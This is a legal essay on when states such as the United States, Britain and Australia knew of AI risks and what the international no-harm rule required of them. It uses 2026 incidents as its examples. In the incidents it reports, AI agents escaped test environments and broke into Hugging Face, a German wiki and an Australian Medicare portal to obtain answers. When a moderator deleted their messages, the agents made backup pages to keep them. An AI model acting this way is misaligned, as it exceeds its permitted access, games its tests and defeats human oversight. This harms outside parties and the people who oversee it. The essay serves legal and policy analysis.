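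Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A state that hosts AI companies might respond that nobody would ask for new law if existing law already bound it. Several states made a similar argument about climate change, claiming that the climate treaties had displaced their customary duties. As Brunnée notes, the judges rejected this argument and held that the treaties and customary duties apply side by side. A campaign for an AI treaty is therefore not evidence that states owe each other nothing until they sign one, although a treaty could settle questions the no-harm rule leaves open, including how much warning is enough to bind a state.

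## Who knew what in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Until July 2026, a host state could answer warnings about AI agents by saying that nobody had publicly confirmed a case of one breaking into a stranger's computers. Over the next few months more break-ins came to light, several of them older than the July one. They did little damage, but journalists, parliaments and lawyers have since worked out much of who learned what and when, so the knowledge requirement can now be tested on real events.

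### The incidents

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

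Accounts differ on how long the Hugging Face incident lasted. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said it lasted several days, and Bloomberg's, who said hours. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the attack to 11 July. The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, gives roughly two and a half days. The dates fit if the agents were active online for two days before they turned to Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources were probably describing only the break-in itself.

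Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion a few days later without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) dates this to May. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, and the agents then created backup pages. OpenAI employees visited the site after the activity stopped. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

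Hashim (2026) writes in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* that Google's models hacked other companies in May, and that Google found out in July but did not disclose it until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in mid-September. He also cites the safety research organisation Transluce, which traced attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into websites back to 6 March and found signs of them as late as 16 September.

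In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had got into two websites and a cybersecurity company's internal network. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, adds a fourth Anthropic incident, reported on 9 September. In July, a test of OpenAI's models by Britain's AI Security Institute also reached GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

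### The Australian breach

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is thought to be the first time an AI agent hacked a government system on its own. The breach is unusually well documented because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reviews these documents. The timeline combines that article with Hashim's dates for OpenAI's meetings and with ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

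| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, apparently without mentioning it |
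| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start checking it; OpenAI's head of global policy meets senior officials, again apparently without mentioning it |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists |
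| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting incidents and discloses several, but not this one |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 22 September | First technical exchange between OpenAI and the government |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York, having complained to Altman by telephone |
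| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary committee in Sydney |

Australian accounts date the breach to 19 June and American ones to 18 June because of the time difference. OpenAI said publicly that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its email, however, the company admitted that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, so Albanese was right that the agent had written to it. Everyone agrees that there is no evidence the agent saw patient records. California's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Australian portal, it is an overstatement, since Albanese described the contents as non-sensitive.

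News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and both OpenAI and the Australian government contributed to the delay. For the first 54 days OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach, for the next 29 it knew but did not tell Australia, and for the last nine the news was moving through the Australian government. OpenAI said it had been validating the facts before notifying anyone. That is a reason to hold back a full report, but the weakness was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime. A short warning in August would have let the agency close the portal while OpenAI kept checking.

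White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon described new internal measures against rogue agents at the Sydney hearing. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

### What the United States knew by June

No US agency appears to have known on 18 June that an American company's agent was inside an Australian government server. OpenAI didn't know either, so asking the company that day would not have helped. A claimant would have to show that the United States knew, or should have known, of the *risk*.

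The US government knew that the newest models could hack because it had access to one. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although CISA, the agency that helps to defend civilian networks, did not. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI was briefing federal agencies about its own cyber model and starting to brief the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that includes Australia. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks* relays an Axios report of 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos would make massive cyberattacks more likely in 2026.

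All of this concerned people who use a model to attack somebody. But OpenAI had asked the agent in Australia to research medical spending, and nobody told it to break into anything. By June there was some evidence of that sort of behaviour, but it was in private hands. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company later found the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had formed in May. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen powerful models try to break out of their test environments during long tasks. An official who had asked OpenAI in early June whether its agents ever exceeded their instructions might have learned something useful, but this inference is weak because the published accounts do not establish how much OpenAI had understood by then.

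The United States could add that the July attack was, according to Covino and colleagues, the first publicly disclosed and verified case of its kind. A claimant could cite the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned failures of control in 2023, but a government can know that control may fail somehow without knowing that agents sent to look things up will break into websites. For the period before 18 June, the United States has the stronger argument about unprompted intrusions but the weaker one about misuse.

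### What it knew after July

The evidence is much stronger for the period after the attack on Hugging Face, though its quality is uneven. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after somebody notified the FBI. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

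*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and create a post to oversee AI security. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI had not caught the attack in real time. When reporters in the Oval Office asked Trump about controls on AI, he said of the people who run the companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here."

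By 23 July at the latest, the executive branch actually knew that a developer's tests of hacking-capable agents could end in an attack on an outsider. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the July attack may not have harmed another state. That does not help the United States much, because the agents went wherever the answers seemed likely to be. In August, former officials and security experts said in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that there was little reason to assume a federal agency would be spared if such an attack happened again. The same reasoning applies to foreign agencies, one of which had already been hit.

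The more damaging inference is that the US government could have learned of the Australian breach in mid-August, four weeks before Australia did. Once the White House knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test, the obvious question was whether it had happened before. OpenAI was looking into that itself and had found the breach by 12 August, so a federal official could have found out by calling the company that week. The government also had some leverage, having ended public access to two Anthropic models in June.

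The published accounts don't show whether the United States asked OpenAI. If it didn't, a claimant has a good argument that it should have known of the Australian breach from mid-August. If it asked and OpenAI answered, it actually knew and left an ally with an unfixed security flaw in a government website. The best evidence for the United States would be a record that it asked and got no proper answer, which is plausible given how OpenAI allegedly treated California.

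After September, we have little need to infer what states knew. Albanese had announced the breach, the German and Google incidents were public, and on 25 September OpenAI said that its models may have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). According to an ABC News headline from that week, Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax". His opinion does not change what his officials had learned, and "hoax" would not accurately describe an intrusion that OpenAI had admitted.

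### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's pause

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and asks for an injunction and civil penalties. It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

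According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This matters for the no-harm rule because one American organ actually knew by mid-November that the incidents in the news were a small part of the total. From 16 November, federal lawyers could also read the figure in a public court filing.

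In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers also call the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". They argue that OpenAI could foresee it because the company knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. This is an advocate's argument, not yet proved, and not an admission. A claimant can still use the reasoning, because if the danger was plain from facts OpenAI had, a government that had obtained those facts would have seen it too.

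The suit has some value to the United States as a defence against a claim that nobody investigated. California issued subpoenas and, according to the complaint, received little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It then went to court, as a diligent state does when a company will not cooperate. But the defence covers only the autumn and only one state government's efforts.

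In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so a government that had assumed in July that the company would fix the problem had reason to reconsider. A state asked why it did not require a pause could hardly answer that none was feasible, since OpenAI had voluntarily paused for eleven days.

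### Would Australia have a claim?

CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* divides the cyber version of the diligence duty into six elements. The table applies them to the June breach, as if Australia had brought a claim against the United States.

| What Australia must show | How it would fare |
|---|---|
| A private party or third state acted against Australia's rights | Probably, since the agent entered a government server without permission |
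| The act came from or through US territory | Likely, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco, though it could have run the agent on computers elsewhere |
| The act would have been unlawful if the United States had done it | Disputed |
| It had serious adverse consequences | Doubtful, since the agent took statistics and file names and left one small test file |
| The United States had actual or constructive knowledge | Weak, because knowledge gained in July or August came too late to prevent a breach in June |
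| The United States could act and did not take all feasible measures | It could act on the company; whether it did enough depends on what it knew |

Australia would probably lose a claim over the Medicare portal breach, both because the harm was not serious enough and because of the timing. The breach is more useful as evidence that the respondent state had notice of the risk. If an agent from the same company did real damage to a foreign hospital in 2027, the claimant would cite the breach prominently.

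The disputed element depends on whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent, or even knowledge, a question van Benthem raised on 2 October in a post for EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. She lists the year's incidents, then imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Van Benthem assumes that states have a duty to respect each other's sovereignty in cyberspace, which some states dispute, and looks for the elements of that duty in states' published positions. She takes two ways of breaching the duty from the *Tallinn Manual*: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping its governmental functions.

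Infringing territory does not obviously require a guilty mind, since a patrol that crosses a border because of a bad map has still crossed it. "Usurping" a function is harder to do by accident, although a state can interfere with one unintentionally. The general law of state responsibility leaves any requirement of intent to the particular rule. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is moving away from intention and towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, partly because opaque and autonomous systems make intent hard to establish. But reasonable foreseeability is close to constructive knowledge, so the knowledge requirement would return in another form.

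For the United States, the cyber version of the duty covers accidents only if sovereignty can be breached unintentionally. If it can't, an agent that accidentally enters a foreign server does nothing that would be unlawful for a state, and the third element is not met however often this happens. Australia would then have to rely on the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, which applies even if no one acted unlawfully. If accidents do count, Australia would still need to prove that the United States had the required knowledge, because the agent belonged to OpenAI and not the government.

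### Britain's own test

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so its tests count as Britain's own conduct. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Knowledge reached a state more directly in this incident than in any other that year. The state organ that ran the test also detected the problem and had the power to end it, so Britain had actual knowledge from the moment of detection. By contrast, after an incident in its own tests, the private evaluator Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and a government would have learned of it only if one of the two companies had passed it on.

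Britain faces little legal risk if a breach of sovereignty requires knowledge. Otherwise, its lack of knowledge is no defence, and it would have to argue that reaching GitHub did too little to infringe anyone's sovereignty, or that no such rule exists for cyber operations, as it has maintained for years. Under the strict view, which doesn't require knowledge, a government that tests models itself would be responsible for every accident, while one that leaves testing to companies would be responsible only for what it knew or should have known. That is a reason to be careful with the strict view, at least until states say clearly that they accept it.

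Britain is more exposed on whether it knew of the risk. OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its models had escaped a test. If the institute's test began after that, Britain already knew that a model could escape, and a claimant would ask what extra precautions it had taken.

### Do small break-ins make a catastrophe foreseeable?

After 2026 a host state cannot seriously argue that further intrusions are unforeseeable, because the activity is known, several developers are involved, and the harm can reach other countries. The same facts support two quite different readings of whether catastrophe is foreseeable.

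On the worried reading, the damage was small because of what the agents happened to run into. The agent in Australia was refused by one health body and moved on to the next source. If the figures it wanted had been inside a hospital's control system, it might have entered that system. The agents on the German wiki made backups when a human tried to delete their messages, a modest example of software working around someone who is trying to stop it. The UN panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack leans towards this reading. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

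The other reading starts from the agents' goal, which was to get answers to questions. They broke rules to get them, but there is no sign that they tried to destroy anything or hold on to power. The Hugging Face attack came out of a test of hacking ability, and better containment would have prevented it. Stealing exam answers shows that an agent is good at theft, but causing mass death would take several more steps, each uncertain. The employees' warning is a forecast, and Bonta's lawyers chose it because it suited their case.

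OpenAI's 80 harmless losses of control put only a loose upper limit on the risk of disaster from each one. If each had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all 80 without one would have been about 4% (0.96 to the power of 80), so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% per incident, the chance would have been about 45%, so a run without disaster would be unsurprising. The record is therefore compatible with no risk of disaster, and also with a risk that would be intolerable if incidents continued at this rate. The calculation also treats the incidents as alike, although the models are getting more capable and the containment may be getting better.

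The dispute is about whether a catastrophe would take only the same behaviour with a worse target, or something no agent has yet done, such as keeping its access while competent people try to remove it. Detailed logs of the 80 incidents would help settle this because they would show how the agents behaved when somebody tried to stop them. OpenAI has these logs but, according to the complaint, has given California only high-level descriptions of some of the incidents.

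## From what date a state knew, and what it must then do

A court judges a government on what it knew at the time, so a state suing the United States over harm from AI has to identify when the US government learned enough about the risk. Suppose a developer released a model in March 2025, and in 2027 someone uses it to cripple a foreign port. If the government learned of that kind of danger only in April 2026, it did nothing wrong by allowing the release, and the court would look at what it did about the model afterwards. If it already knew in November 2023, the claimant could challenge its decision to allow the release.

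The law also has to bind the state on the relevant date. In the 1850s a British-American commission ruled on American slave ships that British officials had seized. The umpire held Britain responsible for seizures made while the slave trade was still lawful, but not for those made after it became contrary to international law. By the same reasoning, if the no-harm rule first covered AI in 2025, say, a court could not find a breach in 2023. It could still use what officials learned in 2023 as evidence of what they knew when the rule began to bind the state.

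### Srebrenica and the start of the duty

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the enclave of Srebrenica and killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. Bosnia argued that the government in Belgrade, which had armed and financed those forces, shared the responsibility. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice did not find Serbia complicit, because an accomplice must act with full knowledge of the facts, and nobody had shown that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men. But the court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, which requires less knowledge. That duty arises when a state "learns of, or should normally have learned of," a serious risk of genocide, even if the state isn't certain that genocide will happen.

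The phrase "should normally have learned of" describes constructive knowledge, which the Court had left undefined in Corfu Channel. The judges still relied mostly on what Belgrade had been told. They wrote that Belgrade "could hardly have been unaware" of the danger once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. Its leaders had long known of the hatred between the two communities in the area, but the judges did not date the risk from that general awareness. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to let in the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this", but Milošević denied saying so.

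A state bringing a claim over AI could use both parts of this reasoning. The United States would only need to have known of a serious risk, not that a catastrophe was coming. But the claimant would do better to date that knowledge from an event that clearly raised the danger than from years of general unease.

The judgment is an imperfect precedent. Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the judges said they were not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent. Serbia was also bound by two 1993 orders from the Court, one of which required it to ensure that armed groups under its influence committed no genocide. No court has given the United States a comparable order about AI.

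### Can a state break the duty before anyone is harmed?

The judges held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. If the killers had turned back, Serbia would not have been responsible, however little it had done. They relied on Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs.

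Suppose a government learns of a danger in April 2026, does nothing, and an attack follows in March 2027. Under Article 14(3), the breach occurs in March 2027, but the court examines all eleven months of inaction. If no attack ever comes, there is no breach, even though the government ignored the danger.

The host state could point out that the Commission used the Trail Smelter case to illustrate Article 14(3). The Commission considered the obligation to prevent damage by air pollution to have been breached for as long as the smelter went on polluting. This suggests the Commission thought the article applied to the no-harm rule.

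The claimant would answer by citing the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, which listed failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess environmental impact as possible breaches, with no need to prove harm. Brunnée argues in a Völkerrechtsblog post that harm was never an element of the duty, since its purpose is prevention.

Her reading makes better sense of a duty to prevent, but the opinion does not settle the matter for AI. The Court had already found that greenhouse gases were causing significant harm, so it was deciding whether a claimant must link a particular state's conduct to existing harm. It did not have to consider a disaster that has never happened. The two rulings also cannot be reconciled by saying that the no-harm rule requires only effort while Article 14(3) concerns results, because the Court described the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of effort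 too, and still held that a state breaches it only if genocide occurs.

The claimant probably has the stronger argument, because the climate opinion concerns the no-harm rule itself and the 2007 judges said they were not setting a general rule. The host state could reply that an advisory opinion about the atmosphere is weak authority for finding a state in breach over software that has harmed nobody. Failing that, the claimant could argue that the host state failed to assess the risk, as in the road case.

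It is also unclear who could complain before any harm occurs. In the climate opinion, the Court held that states owe their duty to protect the climate to all other states, because all share an interest in things such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore invoke a breach. An uninjured state can ask for the breach to stop and for guarantees that it will not recur, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. Every state has a similar interest in preventing an AI disaster that could kill people anywhere. If a model threatens only one neighbour's power grid, the case looks more like an ordinary dispute between two countries.

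### When did governments know about the climate?

States have already argued at length about when they knew that greenhouse gases cause harm. The science is much older than any plausible date of notice. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024), which covers the hearings in The Hague, notes that Eunice Newton Foote demonstrated carbon dioxide's effect on temperature in the mid-1800s, but one scientist's experiment does not put governments on notice.

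Vanuatu and the Melanesian Spearhead Group, a regional organisation, told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that the risks had been known since the 1960s (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). A list of annexes published by the court (ICJ, 2024) includes two pieces of evidence for this claim, a message from President Lyndon Johnson to Congress on 8 February 1965 and an expert report by the historian Naomi Oreskes on what government circles knew. Johnson told Congress that his generation had altered the atmosphere, partly through a steady increase in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. His message is strong evidence that the United States knew about the increase, but weak evidence that he knew of the harm, because he did not mention warming.

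The record grew stronger over the next three decades. The International Court of Justice recounts that in 1979 experts at the First World Climate Conference thought it "plausible" that more carbon dioxide would gradually warm the lower atmosphere. In 1985 scientists from 29 countries concluded that greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century. The UN General Assembly noted the emerging evidence with concern in 1988, and the IPCC published its first report in 1990. In 1992 a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate opened for signature.

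An old industrial power would prefer one of the later dates, because much of its pollution came earlier. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic quoted by EcoWatch, said the United States had used its time at the hearings to "reject the notion of historical responsibility". The safest date for a claimant is 1992, because a state can hardly deny knowing about a danger it signed a treaty to prevent.

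The Court left the dates open. Völkerrechtsblog's *Timing the Environment in International Law* finds hints in the opinion, where the judges began their history with a 1968 General Assembly resolution and tied awareness of climate change to the IPCC, created in 1988. The 1968 hint is weak because the passage the judges quoted lists air and water pollution, erosion, waste and noise but does not mention the climate. The Court said only that scientific understanding may affect when the obligation arose. Fenlock and Reisch overstate this in *Major emitting countries knew of climate risks decades earlier than claimed*, where they write that the Court dated the obligation from when countries knew of the foreseeable risks.

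Judges deciding actual cases have tended to pick dates that are hard to dispute. In the Urgenda case, brought by a Dutch environmental group, a court in The Hague found in 2015 that the Netherlands had known of the risks of climate change since 1992 and certainly since 2007. In 2024, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights took it as fact that states are aware of climate change but did not say since when. Neither court needed an early date, because the challenged policies were recent. Early dates matter chiefly to claimants seeking compensation for old conduct.

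Some participants in the climate case tried to avoid the problem by arguing that the breach was continuous. On that argument, a government that never required AI developers to contain their tests would be in breach from the day it knew enough until the day it acted. The claimant could then rely on a late date and still complain about everything since then. Others argued that many omissions add up to one wrongful act, which would date the breach from the earliest omission. That argument is unlikely to work for AI, because the Commission limited the idea to obligations that concern a whole pattern of conduct, such as the prohibitions of genocide and apartheid.

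### Candidate dates for AI

The table lists the main dates a claimant against the United States could propose.

| Date | Event | What it would show | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the statement on extinction | The people building frontier models feared the worst | It is one sentence and describes no activity or mechanism |
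| October and November 2023 | President Biden's order on AI; the Bletchley Declaration | The government accepted that frontier models might cause a catastrophe | Nobody had evidence that any existing model could |
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help make biological weapons | There was a plausible indication of risk from one model | Failing to rule something out is not finding it, and a laboratory trial of 2025 models found no clear effect |
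| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | An administration keen to speed up AI saw similar risks | The plan describes possible risks, mainly to American security |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and discloses talks with US officials | Officials were discussing a model that could find and exploit flaws in software used everywhere | Anthropic held the model back and helped to get the flaws fixed |
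| June 2026 | Export controls end public access to two Anthropic models | The government could stop a model, and probably feared what foreign users would do with it | The controls may reflect rivalry with China, and they were themselves a precaution |
| 23 July 2026 | The White House confirms a briefing on the Hugging Face attack | The executive knew that agents could attack outsiders without instructions to do so | The damage was small and better containment would have prevented it |
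| 23 September 2026 | Australia discloses the breach of its Medicare portal | An American company's agent had entered a foreign government's server | The agent took non-sensitive data |
| 2 December 2026 | US agencies acknowledge AI discoveries affecting cryptography in use | The government knew of weaknesses that could expose people in any country | It saw no immediate and widespread threat, and urged a faster switch to newer standards |

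The right date depends on the danger alleged. For hacking by people who misuse a model, April 2026 is a strong candidate, and the June controls make it hard to argue for a much later date. For agents that break out on their own, 23 July is the earliest date with good evidence of actual knowledge in the executive branch. For help with making a pathogen, the table shows at most that the state had reason to find out.

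In the Bletchley Declaration, as in the 1992 climate convention, governments themselves acknowledged a danger. But the convention followed a scientific report that governments had reviewed, while the declaration came before most of the evidence about AI. A host state can therefore argue that it did not yet know the danger was real and that the declaration was a precaution.

A state may know enough to be bound by one duty long before it knows enough to be bound by another. Foster (2024) argues in *Due Regard for Future Generations* that the no-harm rule becomes more relevant as people learn more about the consequences of human activity. She quotes a 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, in which the Court held that states must give proper weight to new standards even when they continue "activities begun in the past". An AI developer would not be exempt because it began work before 2023,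 and its government would have to reconsider its rules as the evidence came in.

### Finding out, warning and acting

The duty to investigate takes the least knowledge to trigger. A state that knows companies are training frontier models, and has a plausible indication that such models could do serious harm abroad, has reason to ask questions and run tests. The duty could therefore date from late 2023, if the rule covers AI at all. The United States, as host state, would reply that it did investigate, since it set up a testing institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The claimant would then have to show that the testing was inadequate.

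Warning other states requires more definite knowledge, because a vague warning is useless. If a government tells Portugal only that advanced AI may be dangerous, Portugal's power companies won't know what to repair. Once a government has something specific to report, as Albania had, it has little excuse for silence, since sending a warning takes almost no effort.

In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice also held that, before any emergency, a state must notify and consult others where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to decide how to prevent it. The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention would have the state hold off authorising the activity for up to six months while it waits for a reply. That would be awkward for AI, because a developer could be ready to release its next model before the wait ends. Anthropic released Claude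 Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

A warning can also do damage. If the United States had named the weak cryptographic algorithms in December, it would have helped governments protect themselves, but it would also have helped thieves choose targets. The 2001 articles allow a state to withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. Whether the United States met that condition in December depends on what states outside its classified channels could have done with more detail, and on whether it offered them any.

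How much a state must know before it has to act to prevent harm depends on what the action would cost. The Court held in the climate opinion that states are expected to use readily available technology where it can deal with a risk. A government that has learned that agents escape from tests could require every developer to adopt the containment OpenAI now uses, at modest expense, and could justify this without believing that a catastrophe is coming. Stopping all frontier training would cost vastly more, so a court would need much stronger evidence to call it the only reasonable response.

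A state also needs time to act after it learns of a danger. Albania had almost two hours, which was enough to send a radio message. Congress could not pass a licensing law in two weeks, but an official could telephone a developer the same day. The date of breach therefore falls some time after the date of knowledge, and sooner for simple measures.

### The means to act

A state that knows of a risk has no duty to do what it cannot do. In the genocide case the International Court of Justice assessed Serbia's capacity to influence the killers by the country's distance from the events and the strength of its links with them, and added that a state may act only within international law. Serbia did not control the territory around Srebrenica, but it had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb forces, and the Court found that it had "manifestly refrained" from using the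 influence those ties gave it.

The United States has far more power over its own AI companies than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb army. It can pass laws, send inspectors and, as in June 2026, cut off access to a model. It has little power over a model whose weights people abroad have already downloaded, and no power to raid a laboratory in China.

In the genocide judgment, the Court held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states, each doing its duty, might have succeeded together. American officials therefore could not defend inaction by arguing that restrictions are useless because a Chinese company would soon build the same model. They could still argue that restrictions would be harmful because they would hand the lead to developers who take less care. A government that relies on this argument has to show that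 it weighed the danger and chose the safer course. It would also need to explain why measures that take little effort, such as keeping tests off the internet, would make it lose the lead.
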